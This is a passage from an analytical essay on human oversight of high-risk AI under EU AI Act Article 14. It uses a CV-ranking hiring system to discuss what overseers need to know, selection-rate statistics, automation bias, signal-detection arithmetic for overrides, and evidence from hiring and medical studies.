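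Article 14 is closer to the risk-based view, since its stated aim is to reduce risks. These include risks to fundamental rights, and the Charter counts dignity among those rights, so a lawyer could argue that oversight should address the risk of being judged without any human attention. But Article 14 concerns the provider's design and the overseer's abilities, and does not give the applicant a right to speak to a person. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives that right for the automated decisions it covers.

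A recruiter who listens politely to the applicant ranked 212th, but cannot change the ranking or find out why the score was low, has not given her a meaningful hearing. On the dignity view, the human does not have to outperform the machine, but still needs causal power and epistemic access. In one respect, this view requires more knowledge than the risk-based view, because the recruiter has to know what the system did with one particular CV to answer this applicant, whereas spotting a faulty list requires knowing how the system behaves across many applicants.

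## What the overseer must know, and who must supply it

Besides knowing what the software did with one CV and how it treats applicants as a group, the recruiter needs a general idea of what it does well and badly. Article 14(4) covers this knowledge briefly, in points (a) and (c), and other articles determine where the facts come from.

### The facts behind each ability

In the European Commission's consolidated text, point (a) begins with a proper understanding of the system's "relevant capacities and limitations". For the ranking system, the recruiter would need to know what the score estimates, how often it is wrong, for which jobs and kinds of CV, and how errors are measured. These facts are the same for every customer who uses that version of the system.

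Point (a) also requires that she be able to monitor the system's operation, which depends on current information. She or a colleague has to know which version is running, whether incoming CVs resemble those the software company used in testing, what scores the system is giving, and how often recruiters depart from them.

To detect anomalies, a recruiter overseeing the system needs to know how its scores are usually distributed. Suppose 8% of applicants usually score above 80, and one Monday 40% do. The pool may be unusually strong, or an update may have shifted the scale, but a recruiter who has never seen the usual figure has no reason to ask. Article 14(4)(a) covers "addressing" anomalies as well as detecting them, so she also needs to know whom to alert and whether to keep using the scores in the meantime.

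Point (c), on interpreting the output correctly, is mainly about individual results. The recruiter has to know what a score of 80 means, whether the difference between 80 and 76 is large enough to matter, which parts of the CV the software could read, and what raised or lowered the score. Point (c) refers to the interpretation tools "available", but that word gives a company only a weak argument for not building any, because Article 13(1) separately requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

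### From the model's developer to the recruiter

The software company may lack some of these facts. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with an Italian bank on a hiring system much like the one in the example. Such software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into numbers, scores the match and produces a shortlist, from which a person chooses. The paper concentrates on the hardest case, in which the company builds these steps on another firm's general-purpose language model. The company is responsible for the finished system but may not know enough about the model to show that the system complies, and the employer then has trouble overseeing it. The paper explains how such gaps arise but does not measure how common they are.

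The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote Article 25(4), which now requires the company and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply fully. How much of this a small software company gets from a large model developer will presumably still depend on the small company's bargaining power. If the developer never discloses a weakness and the company's own tests do not reveal it, the company cannot warn the recruiter about it in any later document.

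The technical documentation is the company's fullest account of what it does know. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions made about the people concerned, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, and how people labelled it. It must also include the measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory impact, test logs, and signed, dated test reports.

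None of this documentation has to go to the employer. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, it is meant to demonstrate compliance and inform national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess certain products. Small and medium-sized companies may give the required elements in a simplified form and, since the Omnibus, so may somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

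The employer does receive the instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists their minimum contents. Some items are administrative, such as hardware needs, maintenance and the provider's contact details, which a recruiter who finds a fault will want. Others bear directly on oversight. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics behind that figure, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also describe the oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output, and any changes to the system that it decided on in advance, such as retraining.

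The Act requires the information that would help most with a particular list only under certain conditions. The company must describe the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output, and provide information for interpreting that output, "where applicable". It must give performance for specific groups and specifications for the input data "when appropriate", and explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs "where relevant". The company is the first to judge whether each condition holds. In hiring, where discrimination is the obvious risk, it could hardly defend leaving out performance by group. But a company that tested only for differences between women and men has no figures to give on age or disability.

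Even an item without a qualifier can be unclear to the employer. If the instructions state an accuracy of 90%, that may mean the software agreed with nine in ten past hiring decisions. The figure would then measure how closely the software copies earlier recruiters, including their prejudices. Annex IV requires the company to explain why its metrics are appropriate, but in the technical documentation rather than the instructions. Article 13 requires the company to give the employer the metric and the result, but does not expressly require it to justify the choice of metric or hand over the test reports.

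### Logs and training

Instructions describe a system as the company knew it when it wrote them. Logs, which automatically record events during use, can show what happened afterwards. The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The company that makes a ranking system therefore has to work out for itself whether those purposes require recording the model version, the text extracted from each CV, the score and the recruiter's changes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, an engineering guide, recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps,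 expected outputs and user changes.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* takes a stricter view. It argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight, which a log of the software's activity misses. This probably overstates what the law requires, since the legislators required a record of the people involved for biometric identification but not for other systems. Recording what people did is still sound practical advice, because an employer with no record of who changed what cannot separate the software's mistakes from its recruiters'. It is less clear whether such records would prove that anyone exercised oversight.

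Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs for at least six months (datenschutz notizen, *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, but only for logs under its control (European Commission, *Article 26*). An employer that rents the ranking system as a web service may control none of them. Neither article gives it an express right to the copies on the provider's servers, so it would be wise to include one in the contract. Six months is also short for an employer that hires twice a year, and data protection law may require it to delete rejected applicants' files. After deleting the names, it can still keep totals, such as how many women applied and how many it invited.

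The employer then has to make sure the recruiter knows all this. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary training, but it does not prescribe the content or expressly oblige the employer to show them the instructions. Overseers who know the job still need to know about the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) reports on workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier using the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points. Although they could have graded the tests themselves, they lacked information about the AI and asked for more insight into its capabilities. The workshops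 recorded what participants experienced and wanted, but did not establish which approach catches the most errors.

### Where the information runs out

The table matches each ability with the facts it needs and the party that has them.

| Ability | Facts the overseer needs | Legal source | Who holds them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand capacities and limitations, point (a) | What the score estimates; error rates overall and by group; jobs and CVs it handles badly | Article 13(3)(b); in more detail, Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider, which gives the deployer a selection | No express duty to give the deployer test reports or the reasons for the metrics |
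| Monitor operation, point (a) | Current version; scores given; whether today's applicants resemble those in the tests; recruiters' changes | Articles 12, 19, 26(5) and 26(6) | Provider or deployer, depending on who controls the logs | No list of minimum log contents for ranking systems; no express right to logs held by the other party |
| Detect and address anomalies, point (a) | Usual range of scores; selection rates by group; known faults; whom to alert | Articles 13(3)(a) and (b), 26(5) and 72 | The deployer has its own outcomes; the provider has its tests and perhaps data from other customers | No express duty to calculate selection rates during use, or to combine them across employers |
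| Interpret the output, point (c) | Meaning of the scale; what the software read; main reasons for this score; its reliability for this applicant | Articles 13(1), 13(3)(b)(iv) and (vii), and 13(3)(d) | The provider designs the display; the overseer sees the result | The instructions need to cover explanations only "where applicable", which need not mean reasons for every score |

The provider knows the product but sees little of how employers use it. Each employer sees its own decisions without knowing how the product performed in testing. The worst gaps concern facts that someone can learn only by adding up many outputs.

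### A pattern that no single file can show

Suppose the software company, in its instructions, tells employers to compare the share of women they invite with the share of men, and to investigate if the lower rate is less than 0.80 of the higher. This figure resembles a rule of thumb in American employment guidance. Article 13 contains no such threshold, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act contains no specific guidance on what degree of unequal treatment is unacceptable, so the company chose the 0.80 figure itself.

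After a year, the employer finds that it invited 30% of the women who applied and 40% of the men. Dividing 0.30 by 0.40 gives 0.75, which is below the threshold.

No recruiter could have seen this in a single application. One woman's file shows a score of 61, a two-year gap and no management experience. Each could be a fair reason to reject her, and the recruiter cannot tell from the file what score a man with the same history would have received. A second recruiter who rereads a sample of rejected CVs one by one has the same difficulty, however carefully he reads. Gaube and colleagues use group fairness as their example of something overseers monitor in aggregate data over days or weeks, rather than in individual decisions.

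Somebody therefore has to count how many women and men applied and how many of each the employer invited. The employer also needs the software's original ranking and the recruiters' final choices. The ranking screen may not show all of this information. If women and men reached the top of the list at equal rates and the gap appeared only in the invitations, the software is probably not the cause.

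It is also easy to read too much into the ratio when there are few applicants. With ten applicants in each group, rates of 0.30 and 0.40 mean three women and four men, and inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If the employer had drawn the seven names at random from all twenty, women would get three places or fewer in exactly half of all draws, and men would in the other half. Seven places cannot be divided equally, and even a split of four to three gives a ratio of 0.75, so a random draw would fail the company's threshold every time. With 100 applicants in each group, a random draw would produce 30 or fewer women among the 70 invited about 9% of the time. With 1,000 in each group, the chance of 300 or fewer women among the 700 invited is roughly two in a million. The ratio is 0.75 in all three cases, so a threshold without a minimum number of applicants is bad guidance.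 Small employers would investigate differences caused by chance and then, quite reasonably, learn to ignore the alarm.

A gap too large to be chance still doesn't prove discrimination. Suppose the employer has two kinds of vacancy and invites half the applicants for one and a fifth for the other, regardless of sex. If two-thirds of the men apply for the first kind and two-thirds of the women for the second, the overall rates are 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women. To find out what happened, the employer has to compare rates within each kind of vacancy and then read individual files. Even when the ratio is 1.00, individual applicants may have been assessed wrongly, for example because the software failed to read half of someone's CV.

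The Act is less clear about who must calculate the ratio. Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the company's instructions largely determine what the employer must monitor. An employer that never calculates the ratio is probably in breach if the instructions call for it, but a duty to calculate it is much harder to establish if they omit it.

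Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, which suggests that the company should supply this information. But the European Commission's *Article 72* text refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. The article gives the company no power to demand figures from employers, and Article 26(5) requires employers to inform the company only "where relevant". The Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring systems, and could use them to specify which group figures companies should ask for.

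Personal data law complicates the count for some groups. The GDPR's special categories of sensitive data include ethnic origin and health, but not sex. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. It expressly does not oblige them to look for bias. One safeguard forbids letting other parties access the data, so forty employers could not send their applicants' ethnic origins to the software company for a joint analysis. They could perhaps each calculate their own rates and share only the totals.

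The employer also has a reason not to calculate the ratio. Once it has grounds to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider and the authority and to suspend use. A ratio of 0.75 among twenty applicants is hardly sufficient grounds, but the same ratio among two thousand applicants for the same kind of vacancy would be difficult to dismiss. An employer that never calculates the ratio is less likely to have such grounds, although its ignorance would not excuse a breach of its duty to monitor.

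### Understanding a model that nobody fully understands

An overseer may know that women receive lower scores without knowing why. When software built on a large language model gives one CV 78 and another 74, even its engineers may be unable to explain the difference. Punzi and colleagues distinguish corporate secrecy from a deeper opacity that remains even when anyone can inspect the model. If "properly understand" in Article 14 required an account of the model's inner workings, nobody could lawfully oversee such a system, and the article would effectively ban its use in hiring.

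Some texts suggest the demanding reading. Recital 72, in the version on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* page, calls for designs that let deployers understand how the system works, evaluate its functionality and understand its strengths and limitations. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises in a non-binding guide that people can monitor a system only if they understand how it works, and that its design should allow them to interpret its reasoning as well as its results. But "how it works" also has an ordinary meaning, the sense in which most people know how a refrigerator works. A recruiter knows how the software works in this sense if they know that it extracts text from a CV, compares that text with the job advertisement and scores the resemblance.

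The wording of Article 14 favours this more modest reading, since it refers to understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and the legislators dropped the word "fully" from the original proposal. A workable test is whether the recruiter can predict where the system is likely to go wrong, recognise the signs when it does, and tell what that would mean for the applicant. Similarly, anaesthetists have long put patients to sleep safely without a complete theory of how the drugs cause unconsciousness, because they know the doses, the warning signs and the patients at special risk.

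The comparison also shows how demanding this reading is. Anaesthetists rely on decades of observation of drugs that stay the same, while a software company can replace its model overnight. Testing shows how a system behaves only under the conditions tested. If the tests included no applicants with foreign degrees, the recruiter, who has no theory of how the model works, has no basis for predicting how it will treat them. An opaque model therefore needs more testing, across more kinds of applicant and again after each significant update. Even if its interface is easy to use, a company that cannot say for which applicants its scores are unreliable has arguably not enabled anyone to understand the system's relevant limitations.

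Knowing how the software usually behaves helps less with a single score. If the recruiter knows that one score in ten is badly wrong, she still doesn't know whether the one in front of her is. The software may display reasons, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what determined the score. Experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help people catch errors. At a minimum, the recruiter should be able to see what the software extracted from the CV, because she can compare that with the original without knowing anything about the model. She may also need to explain her decision, since Article 86 gives people the right, in certain cases, to have the deployer explain the system's role in a decision about them.

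### Trade secrets and too much information

Software companies can fairly object that if they share more, competitors could copy an expensive design and, if the details leaked, applicants could fill their CVs with whatever raises the score. But most of the facts the recruiter needs are about what the system does. She needs to know that its scores are unreliable for people who have changed careers, but she doesn't need the code or numerical weights that cause this. Article 13's list of what the instructions must contain has no exception for trade secrets, but the most sensitive design details go into the technical documentation, which is not meant for customers.

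Test reports and the reasons for choosing a metric still cause conflict, because they can reveal a good deal about a product, yet an employer needs them to judge whether a figure of 90% means anything. A large employer can ask to inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, or have an outside expert do so, but a small one will probably have to accept whatever the provider discloses. If secrecy prevents the deployer from interpreting the output at all, the provider has failed to meet Article 13(1). The employer would then be in a similar position to the lender in the SCHUFA case, which could not explain a score because the agency had kept its method secret.

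The opposite complaint is that overseers already get too much to read. Article 13(2) requires instructions that are both "concise" and "complete", and a recruiter with four hundred applications and one afternoon will not study a sixty-page manual. Much of the paperwork the Act requires is not about the system's weaknesses. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 down into 87 separate requirements, which four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified. Only a minority directly addressed risks specific to AI, and most concerned organisational processes and documentation. The rest can still be useful, since a signed test report is also documentation, but a long file doesn't show that the recruiter knows what she needs to know.

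The best reply to this complaint is to divide the information by task. The recruiter can learn the system's general limits in training and see an on-screen warning when the software handles a type of CV badly. A supervisor can receive the selection rates every quarter, with the number of applicants beside each rate. Anyone who needs more detail can consult the full instructions. Warnings have to be rare enough to stand out, because recruiters will soon ignore one that appears beside all four hundred names. The company will design most of these screens and has a commercial reason to show few warnings, so an employer should compare what its recruiters see with the limitations listed in the instructions.

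## Automation bias and the detection of errors

A recruiter may have all the information she needs and still invite the system's top fifteen applicants without checking them. Article 14(4)(b) calls this over-reliance automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it is much older than current AI and well documented in aviation, and that researchers understand it mainly as a problem of attention, in which people check less when a machine seems to have checked already.

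In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a recruiter might invite an applicant for a nursing job because the software scored her at 91, even though her CV shows that her registration has lapsed. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The applicant ranked 212th might have exactly the right experience, but nobody opens her CV. Rankings make omission errors especially easy, because the recruiter can stop reading without having to reject anyone.

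People using a machine sometimes make mistakes because they lack information, not because of automation bias. If a recruiter's screen shows only a score, and the software has misread the CV behind it, she has no contrary evidence to ignore. Reminding her to be careful won't give her the information she needs to notice the error.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means trusting an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. Article 14 doesn't mention it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the Act, and Article 14 seems to be the first EU provision to name any cognitive bias. The legislative history doesn't explain the choice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have been less concerned about people wrongly rejecting the machine's advice than about people wrongly accepting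 it, because when the advice is rejected a human has at least made the decision. But wrongly rejecting the advice can also harm people, for example when a sceptical recruiter turns down an applicant whom the system correctly recommended.

### What the duty of awareness requires

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias but controls only some of its causes. The software company designs the screen and writes the instructions. But tiredness, workload, training and accountability for the result also affect how readily a recruiter accepts a score, and most of these depend on the employer. The only express duty concerning the bias still falls on the software company, whose staff may never have visited the workplace where it arises.

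They try to close this gap by arguing that the training and support "necessary" under Article 26(2) depend partly on Article 14. The employer would then also have to enable awareness of automation bias, so far as it controls the causes. This argument is plausible for training but works less well for workload, because an employer that halves a recruiter's caseload may reduce the bias without making her any more aware of it. A duty limited to awareness would therefore not cover reducing workload, which is one of the more promising remedies.

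Enforcement is also difficult. Courts can establish awareness, even though it is a state of mind, as criminal courts routinely establish intent. It is harder to show that the bias affected a decision. One accepted score proves almost nothing, because a careful recruiter might have accepted it too. Proof usually requires many decisions, and preferably an experiment, which would be expensive to run afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told about the bias and whether the timestamps suggest that they were paying attention. An expert would be unnecessary if the log showed that a recruiter had approved forty rejections in a minute.

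The expert also needs to know which outputs were wrong, and in hiring the parties may disagree about that. A software company can choose a threshold for fair selection rates, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer is not bound by that threshold and has to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a printed warning is not enough in itself, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. If awareness alone proves insufficient, they say, providers and deployers must take proportionate measures, based on current research, that actually reduce the bias. A provider can fairly reply that the wording of point (b) asks only for awareness. But paragraph 1 still requires that people can effectively oversee the system, and a provider could hardly claim this if its own trials showed that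 recruiters approve nearly everything, with or without a warning. The argument is therefore stronger as a reading of paragraph 1 than of point (b).

Laux and Ruschemeier also want the harmonised standards to refer to the state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Otherwise a company could show that it is acting against automation bias by designing software that makes recruiters doubt every output. They warn that mistaken overrides are costly for the employer and may violate the rights of the people concerned. Whether more doubt improves decisions depends on how often the system is wrong and how well the overseer can recognise its errors.

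### Counting hits and false alarms

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse this problem with signal detection theory, a standard account of how people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. An overseer who overrides a wrong output scores a hit, one who lets it through commits a miss, and one who overrides a correct output raises a false alarm.

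Her hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and her false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she overrides. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong. (Some studies use the words differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, counts accepting correct advice as a hit.)

Suppose the software gives only two answers, "suitable" and "unsuitable", so that overriding a wrong answer always corrects it. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. The overseer catches 30 of these (60%) and misses 20. She also overrides 10% of the 950 correct outputs, which creates 95 new errors. The total is then 115 errors, more than twice the 50 there would have been without her. If she still caught 60% of the wrong outputs but overrode only 1% of the correct ones, she would create 9 or 10 new errors, and the total would fall to about 30.

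The break-even point follows from the same arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. For every output, the overseer removes *pH* errors on average and adds (1 − *p*)*F*. She reduces the number of errors only if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *H*/*F* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

At a base rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so her hit rate must be more than 19 times her false alarm rate. If she catches 60% of errors, she can override at most about 3.2% of the correct outputs. In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right. In the first case, only 30 of her 125 overrides were right.

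The condition becomes stricter as the system improves, because a person who checks individual outputs has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to override by mistake. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, the ratio has to exceed 99. The overseer who catches 60% of errors and overrides 10% of correct outputs would improve the results of a system that is wrong more than one time in seven, and worsen those of a more accurate system.

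This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. The overseer who leaves 115 errors would still be worthwhile if a missed error were more than about three times as harmful as a mistaken override (95 mistaken overrides divided by 30 corrected errors). A hospital might well consider a missed cancer that much worse than an unnecessary second scan. Such a weighting is harder to justify in hiring, where interview places are limited and either mistake may deprive a good applicant of one. With more than two possible answers, the overseer also has to choose the right replacement, so the condition becomes even stricter.

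*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper about language models that act as overseers, explains that accuracy can change because the judge has become better at telling good work from bad, or merely because it has become more suspicious. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell good work from bad by sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the level of suspicion by the criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. A lower *c* means that the judge needs less evidence to override.

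The overseer who overrides 60% of incorrect outputs and 10% of correct ones has a sensitivity of about 1.5. To cut the second rate to 1% and keep the first at 60%, she would need a sensitivity of about 2.6, so being more careful about overriding isn't enough. If her sensitivity stays the same and she raises her threshold until she overrides only 1% of correct outputs, she will override only about 21% of incorrect ones.

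| Overseer | Errors caught | Errors missed | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 60%, overrides 10% of correct outputs | 30 | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| Same sensitivity, but more reluctant: catches 21%, overrides 1% | 11 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Higher sensitivity: catches 60%, overrides 1% | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The figures are rounded, so they do not all add up exactly. Under the usual assumption of two equally wide bell curves, the less sensitive overseer could get down to only about 47 errors, even with the best possible threshold.

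This is a problem for a duty that concerns awareness. Suppose a warning about automation bias makes the reluctant overseer more suspicious but doesn't help her see which outputs are wrong. She now catches 60% of the errors instead of 21%, but she also overrides 10% of the correct outputs, so the total number of wrong decisions rises from 49 to 115. The applicants are worse off even though she has overcome her automation bias. It is more promising to give her more time, a view of what the software extracted from each CV, and a list of its known weaknesses, because these might help her distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones.

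Interfaces can also shift the threshold without anyone intending it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that people using two different designs can perform equally well overall but show different patterns of error. An employer that looks only at total accuracy would not notice this difference.

### How professionals respond to a faulty system

The experiment most relevant to hiring comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured trustworthiness. They then trained models to predict these results from personal characteristics. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less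 strongly, Germans, while a "fair" model used neither characteristic.

They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either the fair model or the generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. Participants' earnings depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

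Participants took little notice of the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

The participants often overrode the system, but not where it was unfair, so their overrides did not prevent discrimination. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model participants discriminated against women. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. This warning was about discrimination, not automation bias, but the result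 is still a reason to expect less from warnings.

The experiment simplified recruitment to choosing people for an adding-up task, and the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, so the advice may have been less reliable than it looked. Thirteen participants also took part in interviews and workshops, where they said they lacked guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. When their own view of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions remain scarce.

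Medicine has more experiments, and several found the over-reliance that the Joint Research Centre did not. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. There was no real AI, nobody's health depended on the answers, and the suggestions were wrong much more often than a clinical product's would be. The study therefore shows that even experts can be badly misled, but not how often this happens in a hospital.

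A smaller study found omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study had few readers, and its cases included far more AI errors than normal screening would, but the result is consistent with people treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

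Wrong advice can mislead people whether it comes from a machine or a person. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. It is therefore doubtful that a warning specifically about automation would address the cause.

Green cites cases outside the laboratory in which people trusted algorithms too much and others in which they trusted them too little. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges have frequently overridden algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased detention, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An instruction to trust the system less would therefore have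 helped the police but harmed the defendants.

### Where people and AI did well together

A Swedish trial of breast screening had better results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest. According to Sánchez, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, against 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do.

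Gommers and colleagues published the final analysis in January 2026. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers discovered between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). Because these results come from a screening programme with real patients, they are stronger evidence of whether AI can improve a service than a test with planted errors.

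The trial did not measure how much the human adds to the AI, which is the question Article 14 raises. It had no group in which the software decided alone, and nobody planted wrong outputs to see how many the radiologists would catch. The gain may have come largely from the software pointing to the right places, and the radiologists may have corrected many of its mistakes or only a few. The trial also involved only one AI system in one country, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

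Sánchez suggests that such tasks suit people because they are narrow and the advice is easy to check. A radiologist can look at the marked spot, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This might explain why physicians gained almost nothing from the language model GPT-4 in a trial where 50 of them worked through difficult written cases, half with access to the model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Nobody tested the explanation, though, and GPT-4 is now an old model. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) mentions a later trial on treatment decisions in which AI did help physicians, but they did no better with it than the AI did alone.

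Ranking job applicants is probably closer to diagnosis than to finding a spot on an image. A recruiter can quickly confirm that someone holds a driving licence, but to check whether an applicant deserves 78 points rather than 64, she has to assess the CV herself, which is the work the software is meant to replace.

The broadest comparison is a 2024 meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises its finding that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses in decision tasks but gains in tasks that involved creating something. It also led to losses when the AI was better than the human, and gains when it was not. This roughly fits the break-even condition, because a person who overrides a more accurate system needs to be very selective to avoid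 making results worse.

Wilson and colleagues go further than the comparison allows when they infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. A team can perform worse than its AI alone and still do better than the human alone, or than the same human with a worse model. The studies also predate today's systems. But the finding means we can't assume that adding a person to a good system will make it safer.

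Using AI may also weaken the skills people need to oversee it. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that highlights growths raised the share of examinations in which doctors found a potentially precancerous one from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a later study at four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before such software came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only three months before with three months after, so a change in patients could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, it is a serious problem for Article 14, because an overseer who has lost the skill to work unaided is poorly placed to notice when the software fails.

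### Explanations, confidence scores and training

There is only weak evidence that having the system give reasons reduces automation bias. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better, and some in which they increased trust in wrong recommendations. In one study, making a model more transparent reduced people's ability to notice its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

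This may be partly because many explanations are approximations that a separate method calculates after the model has made its prediction. Sánchez notes that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. An explanation can also affect the two quantities in signal detection theory differently. *Beyond Accuracy* sets out two competing hypotheses, that a detailed account of the steps taken makes errors harder to see and that it makes the judge more suspicious of everything.

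Whether an explanation helps the overseer probably depends on whether she can check it against something else. A recruiter who reads "No nursing registration found" knows which part of the CV to check, whereas "Strong overall match" gives her nothing specific to look for and may only reassure her.

Training has a similarly mixed record. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half received suggestions from a language model with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but because every participant had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

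Knowledge of the job seems to help more, though not reliably. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, experience reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found much less automation bias among radiology residents with more training, but it was a small simulation that used written descriptions instead of images. These results are at least a reason for concern when an employer relies on its most junior employee to check the ranking.

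A confidence score shows the overseer the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, which could direct her attention to the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues report that both confidence scores and training have had inconsistent benefits. They are more hopeful about conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the system proceeds without a person, and if it has several, a person picks one. On certain tasks this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from all possible answers. But the guarantee is an average over cases like those used to set the system up, so it could fail for a new kind of applicant. The system also proceeds without human review when the only answer in the set is wrong.

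Another approach is to keep the human and AI judgements separate. *Beyond AI advice* reports that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. A recruiter could grade a sample of CVs before seeing the software's scores, so that she can't anchor on them, and then look at where she and the software disagree. Grading all four hundred applications this way would cancel much of the time saved, but grading a sample might be practical.

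### Green's critique

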